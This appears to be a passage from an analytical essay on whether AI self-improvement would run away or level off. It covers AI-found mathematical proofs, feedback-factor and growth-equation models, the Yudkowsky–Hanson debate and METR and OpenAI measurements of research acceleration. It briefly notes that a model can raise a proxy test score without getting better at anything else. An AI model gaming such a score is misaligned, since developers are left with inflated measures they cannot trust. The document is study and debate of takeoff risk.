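Mathematics is the best place to test these arguments, because a program can check a formal proof step by step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and AIs had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than people resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results didn't come mainly from searching for counterexamples.

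On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm every step within a day or so.

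None of this contradicts Zenil and colleagues, who use proof checkers as an example of how a system can escape the limit they describe. It fits less well with Byrnes's doubt about novelty. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't show which idea to try, and there are far too many possible ideas to test them all, so some of the discernment must have been in the models. Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including how long a certain chain of constructions had to be.

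OpenAI's release of 6 October is useful evidence because much of it lacked formal proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Even if all 17 lacked certificates, they would be fewer than one in ten of the results without them. A model that couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one would have done far worse. However, nobody can read 722 papers carefully in four days, and the company may have used other checks before the release.

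In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks in the release's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This looks more like skilful use of existing methods than invention from nothing, but human mathematicians also rely on a few good tricks.

#### A method that opened other problems

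The best documented case of an AI result that made other results easier comes from work on primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are one example. Each number a in the set is given a weight of 1/(a log a). In 1966, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if a primitive set contains only large numbers, its weights can't add up to much more than 1. The best upper limit anyone had proved was about 1.4.

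Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, describe how GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the conjecture in an autonomous run. In their version, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Start from a number n and divide it by a randomly chosen prime power. Each power of a prime p that divides n has a probability of log p / log n. For n = 12, this means dividing by 2 with probability 28%, by 4 with probability 28%, or by 3 with probability 44%.
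2. Repeat with the result until reaching 1.
3. Every number along the way divides all the numbers before it, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set.
4. The probabilities of visiting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.
5. For large numbers, it is possible to arrange the walks so that these probabilities nearly match the weights, which gives the conjectured limit.

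Mathematicians had apparently overlooked this approach since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. It then worked on other problems. A similar autonomous run settled another conjecture from 1966. Jared Lichtman and others working with the models used the method to find a shorter proof of a result he had proved earlier, and to prove a corrected version of a conjecture that many had seen as unifying the area. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer a separate question of Erdős's.

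This is an insight in Yudkowsky's sense, but a related question about sets of real numbers remains difficult because real numbers lack the divisor structure that the walk depends on. The loop also depended largely on people, who discussed the proof on a public website, recast it, and supplied some of the main steps in later proofs. GPT-5.4 Pro's weights did not change, and nothing suggests that it became better at finding methods of this kind.

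Some results in OpenAI's release build on others, which may be closer to a loop. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, this proof depends on two other new results in the release. Another paper proves that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, or 0.875, and four others in the release cite it. Later that month, *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) used that result to lower the limit to 0.8748867, and *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used it to lower the limit on a related constant from 0.2 to about 0.14. Within weeks, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which puts the limit on the real part at exactly 1/2, made both improvements obsolete. Results that lead to other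 results are easy to find, but many of the follow-ups may be worth very little.

A computer-checked proof can also be correct without helping the next mathematician. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected that people would be able to do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them, but understanding them takes work. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and that leading mathematicians are only starting to understand it. To reuse the method, a model would also have to extract it from the proof, and a proof checker can't confirm that the model has done so correctly.

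#### What a proof checker misses

Even in mathematics, the checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open problems and have Lean check the results. The site's own records include valid proofs of questions that someone had translated into Lean incorrectly. A model trained on every accepted proof might get better at finding badly stated problems, which are often much easier.

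Stating a problem correctly can take expert judgement. Erdős left many of his problems ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

### Outside mathematics

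After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. *Understanding AI* raised the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding. These views are compatible, because a wedding plan is hard to test. The disagreement is about how much of the world can be tested the way mathematics can.

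In fields that rely on experiments, the check on new ideas is reliable but slow. The Defector essay argues that physics is partly safe from AI because only an experiment can decide between equally consistent theories. Its example is an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The example is weak evidence, because physicists have failed at the same task for decades with far more effort, but the argument about experiments is stronger. Zenil and colleagues add that a scientist in an unfamiliar area also has to decide what to measure and which apparent patterns come from the instruments. In such areas, the tests have to improve too.

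Fields that rely on judgement have weaker checks, but combining several weak checks can produce a strong one. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which is only a little better than tossing a coin. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 39%. If four such judges make their mistakes independently, and the model keeps only answers that all four accept, accuracy rises to 68%, slightly better than with the good checker. However, the four judges together reject about 94% of all attempts, including 87% of the right ones. That would be workable for a model that can generate thousands of attempts, but not for a scientist who needs a month for each one.

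It is difficult to make the judges independent. If the four judges are copies of one model that always agree, accuracy stays at 39% no matter how many copies vote. Human experts share prejudices too, but they have different teachers and experiences, and some have an interest in proving the others wrong. A developer could approximate this with models from different companies or with different kinds of evidence, such as a calculation, a historical comparison and a small experiment. Researchers could measure how independent their mistakes would be only in cases where they already know the right answer.

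The choice of what to work on may be harder to check than any answer. According to the Defector essay, good conjectures are limited, and mathematicians have found new ones by struggling with the old ones and developing taste as they did so. If AI solves the famous problems quickly, it will need to find new ones worth solving, and Lean can't check whether a question is interesting. People often learn which questions were fruitful only decades later.

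AI research falls in between. Developers can measure whether a change raises a model's test score, so in Yudkowsky's terms much of the work is definitely testable. But the score is only a proxy for what developers want, and a model can learn to raise it without getting better at anything else. This problem was detectable in the autonomous training run only because there was still an outside test.

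## Would the loop run away or level off?

Gains that keep halving, as in the example about Good's machines, never add up to more than twice the first one. If a better method first raises an AI's score on some broad test by 20 points, the total gain stays below 40 points. If each gain is instead 90% as large as the last, the total approaches 200 points. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit.

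The feedback factor, k, is the average amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. If k is below 1, an initial gain of g produces a total gain of g/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the gains never die away.

### Fermi's pile

In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of further fissions per fission. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes how Fermi's team reached k = 1 in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would need 57 layers. With the 57th in place, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. By then it had doubled 14 times, growing about 16,000-fold.

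In that last run, k was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, the pile would have looked almost the same, and each fission would still have led to about 1,700 others before the chain died out. Likewise, an AI that speeds up its own improvement may still be below the threshold, and a small change could take it across.

But the speed of the process also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that Fermi's pile grew slowly only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out late. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, a round of improvement might be an hour of revising notes or three months of training a new model. If k is 1.1, gains double about every seven rounds, which would take about seven hours in the first case and 21 months in the second.

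An AI's feedback factor could also change as it improves. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets 10,000 times as much computing power but improves itself only ten times as fast as a result. Each later improvement then applies to 10,000 times as much computation, so it is more likely to lead to others, just as adding uranium gives each neutron more atoms to hit. By contrast, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that each further improvement will probably take more effort as AIs become more capable.

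If so, a loop could run away at first and then level off. Suppose k starts at 1.3 and falls by 0.1 each round. After the first gain of 20 points, the gains grow to 34 by the third round, then shrink to almost nothing by the twelfth, for a total of about 237 points. Someone who saw only the first few rounds would have good reason to expect the gains to keep growing.

### Growth equations

Economists usually treat growth as continuous. Let I be an AI's capability, starting at 1, and suppose dI/dt = I^p. The number p measures how much greater capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling I multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p.

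| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at time t | (1 + t/2)² | e^t | (1 − t/2)⁻² |
| At t = 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| At t = 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| At t = 10 | 36 | About 22,000 | Undefined: I grows without limit as t approaches 2 |
| Compared with the last doubling, each doubling takes | 41% longer | The same time | 29% less time |

When p is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into two units of time. Nobody expects a real AI to become infinitely capable, and Ord treats such equations as describing only part of the rise, because they must fail before capability becomes infinite. He also shows that reaching infinite capability in a finite time is harder than the equation suggests. Each trip around a real loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time. Suppose an AI squares its capability every month, going from 2 to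 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. That is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of months. For it to become infinite by a fixed date, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

When k is 0.5, the gains fade away because each improvement helps only once. With a p of 0.5, the AI keeps working at its improved speed, so it never stops gaining, although each doubling takes longer than the last.

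One way to estimate p is to use economic models of research. In these models, two things slow growth: researchers duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find. In the version Ord describes, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips, making the AIs twice as efficient is like hiring twice as many researchers, and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, p is 0.7. Ord cautions that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, meaning more work of the same quality, and that nobody has properly modelled an explosion of intelligence.

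### A ceiling on thinking

An AI that improves only by thinking has fixed weights, a limited context and limited computing power. A simple way to include a ceiling, K, is to multiply the speed by (1 − I/K), so that progress slows as I approaches K. If K is 10, the AI takes 9.4 units of time to reach 9 when p is 0.5, 4.4 when p is 1, and 2.3 when p is 1.5. Stronger feedback gets the AI near the ceiling sooner, but it levels off at 10 in every case.

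A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* pointed out that a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Ord similarly expects a fixed model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold to make some gains and then level off. A model that changes only its notes has even fewer ways to improve. Its weights limit which ideas it can understand and use, its context limits how many it can consider together, and its computing power limits how many it can try.

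Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that physics sets limits, but thought they would not matter if they were far above human ability. This argument works for an AI that can rebuild itself, but less well for one that can't, because the limits of a particular model may be much lower than the limits of physics.

Nobody has measured the ceiling of a leading model, but OpenAI has published some indirect evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. On this view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly bring out abilities the model already has. Pachocki measures progress in pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

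Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, and GPT-4 was apparently far from the limit of what its level of pretraining allowed. But people made most of that progress by changing the weights, so we can't tell how much of it a model could have made with notes alone.

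### Must it flatline or foom?

The growth equations can be used to test Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would either flatline or foom because the range of speeds people could follow is so narrow. Suppose an AI's capability initially grows at 100% a year. It becomes a thousand times as capable after 61 years if p is 0.5, seven years if p is 1, and just under two years if p is 1.5. People could follow all three of these very different paths, so the range is not especially narrow if growth starts at a speed people can follow.

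If the AI works 100 times as fast as the people it replaces, the same three futures take seven months, 25 days and one week. The claim depends mostly on such a jump in speed. Yudkowsky expected one because computers run much faster than neurons, but an AI that thinks 100 times as fast will not work 100 times as fast if it has to wait for training runs and experiments.

A reader of the 2008 posts objected that knowledge compounds only when it spreads into new areas. People who keep working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, meaning they need exponentially more resources to keep making the same amount of progress. If improving an AI is one such problem, its returns should be logarithmic too.

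Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a similar argument based on chess programs. If an AI improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T is roughly T log T. For example, if dI/dt = 1 + ln I, an AI that starts at 1 reaches about 620 after 100 units of time, compared with 101 if its rate of improvement had stayed constant. Feedback modestly speeds up the AI's steady growth, which neither levels off nor runs away.

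Yudkowsky replied that diminishing returns this strong were nearly ruled out by history, because evolution had produced human brains without slowing down, even though it searched blindly. He also thought logarithmic returns were typical of programs that search without understanding. A chess program that examines every line of play needs exponentially more computing power to improve steadily. People seem to improve roughly in proportion to how much they study, because they learn general patterns.

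The reply is only partly convincing. It gives a good reason to expect better returns from an AI that understands its subject, but engineers understand chips very well and still need more and more effort to improve them. The history of evolution is evidence about building better brains, so it doesn't help much in predicting how far one brain can go by finding better methods.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

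In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky made the dispute more precise. He called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability an AI gains when it applies the ability it already has to improving itself. He then set out three positions.

In an intelligence fizzle, k is below 1. An AI that puts w units of work into itself gets back log(w), adds that to the original work, and tries again. If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908 on the first attempt, 6.915 on the second, and practically the same on every later attempt. In this scenario, even millions of copies of a genius like von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. CITP also assumed logarithmic returns, but its AI never stops improving, because it keeps doing new work instead of reinvesting the same 1,000 units.

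Self-improvement that "fizzles" can still produce very large gains. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self Improvement*, a set of course notes, considers an AI that improves its own intelligence and also acquires more computing power. In the notes, self-improvement fizzles if computing power grows less than proportionally with intelligence. Even then, if the two inputs matter equally and computing power grows at a rate proportional to the square root of intelligence, intelligence eventually grows with the sixth power of time. At that pace, it increases about a millionfold when the elapsed time increases tenfold.

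In an intelligence combustion, k is slightly above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed this position to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, no single AI makes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, so AI improves mainly because billions of people, and later many AIs, build on one another's work. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with different people making each advance.

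Hanson's gradual scenario still involves fast growth. He predicted that the world economy would eventually double at a rate somewhere between once a month and once a year. At one doubling a month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. He disagrees with Yudkowsky less about whether AI will cause extremely fast growth than about whether one project will get most of it.

In an intelligence explosion, k is well above 1 and each round is short. Yudkowsky argues that people achieved exponential growth with fixed brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its algorithms and make itself larger and faster. This argument depends on redesign, so it doesn't apply to an AI that can only think better, which is in the same position as people apart from its speed and the number of its copies.

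Hanson's assumption that each AI contributes very little is becoming harder to apply inside the leading companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work. But several companies have gained capable agents at about the same time, which fits Hanson's picture of growth shared among many.

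### What researchers have measured

Most of the measurements cover AI research as a whole, in which people and AIs together change training methods, write code and build new models. These measurements include the effects of redesigning the AI, so none of them isolates improvement through thinking.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AIs did all the work. If "strength" means the feedback factor k, then k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and a first gain of 20 points would lead to a total gain of only 22 to 25 points. Naam argued that progress takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the current pace. He still expected very rapid progress and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated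 AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remained agnostic because the estimate depends on many assumptions.

One of Naam's reasons was that he saw no sign of acceleration. Six weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

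Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Most of this came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

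In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that Naam could have missed the acceleration because it is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

But a doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A rough calculation shows that this also depends on how long each improvement stays useful. In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its old pace. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it was adding about 0.7 to the annual pace. Suppose that all of this help came from improvements made during that year, which overstates their effect because earlier models helped too. Then each year's worth of progress at the old pace would add about 0.4 to it. If an improvement keeps helping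 for only six months before the remaining problems become too hard for it, k is about 0.2, within the range that Naam's estimate implies. If it keeps helping for three years, k is about 1.1. METR's finding is therefore compatible with both a weak loop and a runaway one.

The index is also hard to interpret. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Ord points out that a chess program's rating can rise in a straight line while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the right one. A curve that bends upward on one scale may be straight on another, so nobody can read p directly from an index. Even on an agreed scale, a few years of accelerating returns can't show whether the acceleration will last.

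Other researchers can't check much of this work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. But METR had seen private data when it concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

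Staff estimates are much less useful. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the newest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

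#### OpenAI's jagged frontier

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, is more informative about which parts of research AI can do. Between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. But success varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

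This unevenness matters because the slowest work increasingly sets the pace. If agents did half the work on a project instantly, people would still need time for the other half, so the project would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly. OpenAI made a similar point in September, and added that compute could become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. OpenAI's figures measure research activity, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that they do not establish that the science is moving faster.

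Naam renewed his case with data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR also estimates the length of tasks that AIs can complete, measured by how long they take people. Forecasters have extrapolated from these estimates to predict that AIs will soon do tasks that take people years. Naam compared such forecasts with real work at OpenAI and found that the length of tasks agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them.

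This is a strong objection to forecasts based on benchmarks, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding of acceleration. Agents can make research much faster while still falling short of the forecasts. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which had published less detail than OpenAI.

### A sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI

Byrnes's 2025 forecast is about a kind of AI that nobody has built, so it doesn't depend on any of these measurements. He guesses that getting from that AI's first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. A company with 1,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a person, could do 30 person-years of work in about 11 days if the researchers could divide it perfectly.

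*Hard Takeoff* gives an argument for this forecast. Yudkowsky thought computer hardware had advanced far beyond the theory of how to use it for thinking, so the right algorithm could immediately run on a large amount of fast hardware. Hominid brains grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas he imagined a successful AI expanding onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Companies now have far more hardware than in 2008, so a much better algorithm would have more to run on.

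One reader of *Hard Takeoff* expected an AI's essential code to be small and already well optimised, with most of its mind consisting of what it had learned. Such an AI would gain little by rewriting its core. This is a good objection to a foom that depends on repeated redesign, but a weaker one against Byrnes, who expects the AI to become powerful mainly by learning. Even so, it means the speed of the takeoff depends on how fast the AI can learn, and the same reader stressed that an AI has to test its ideas against the world.

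Language models could also make the takeoff less sudden. If they help researchers find the new algorithm, several companies may find it at about the same time, and the new AI may be only moderately better than systems already in use. Language models could instead make the takeoff more sudden by doing most of Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in a few days. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* thought people would have years of warning, because an AI would need to be very capable before it could do AI theory. Byrnes's scenario would give much less warning, since the new AI would look unimpressive until shortly before the end.

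The main weakness is the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. Nobody has found the algorithm it concerns, and the human brain is the only example of what that algorithm might do. The brain is good evidence that much better ways of learning exist, but not that researchers could improve the first crude version so quickly.

### How thinking could feed redesign

The two routes could help each other. An AI with better methods of thinking could find a better training algorithm. A model trained with that algorithm might judge ideas better or use a longer context well, which would help it find better methods of thinking.

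Two loops that would each level off alone can run away if they feed each other. Suppose each point gained by thinking leads to another 0.6 points of improvement by thinking, and each point gained by redesign leads to another 0.6 points by redesign. If the loops don't affect each other, a first gain of 20 points in either one leads to a total of 50. If each point of either kind also leads to 0.3 points of the other kind, every round produces 90% as much as the last, and the total rises to 200. If the cross-effect is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rounds produce 20, 22, 24.2 and 26.6 points, growing by 10% each time without limit.

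Redesign can also raise the ceiling on thinking. A new model might improve quickly at first as it finds better ways to use its abilities, then level off until its successor arrives with different weights. Thinking could determine how close each model gets to its ceiling, and perhaps how good its successor is, but the time between models would depend on training. In the runaway example, the gains per round grow by 46% a year if a full round takes three months, and about 140-fold a year if it takes a week.

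Ord makes a similar point about real feedback loops. Improving a scaffold may take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines may take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects them to saturate quickly if the rest stays the same. He thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Automation would first shorten each round, making growth faster than exponential. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off.

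Slower loops might also keep progress going after a faster one stalls. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers AIs that improve software, chip design and chip production. It argues that all three together could produce an explosion even if software alone levels off, though the explosion would start more gradually. Effective computing power might grow by a total of 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

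Pachocki gives the most concrete reason to expect better reasoning to improve how models are built. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes how, after OpenAI upgraded the model it was using on open mathematical problems, answers to long-standing questions came one after another. Pachocki suggests that something similar could happen in deep learning, where simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". If so, better reasoning would improve pretraining, which gives models most of their abilities.

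There are some early signs of this. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and that its progress in pretraining sped up sharply in 2026. But it attributes the speedup mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured progress. Also, unlike in mathematics, nobody in deep learning can prove that a new training method will work at full scale without trying it.

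The weakest part of the loop at present seems to be judgement. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and OpenAI's September data showed that they rarely did high-level planning. An agent that could pick the experiments worth running would strengthen the loop much more than one that only ran experiments faster.
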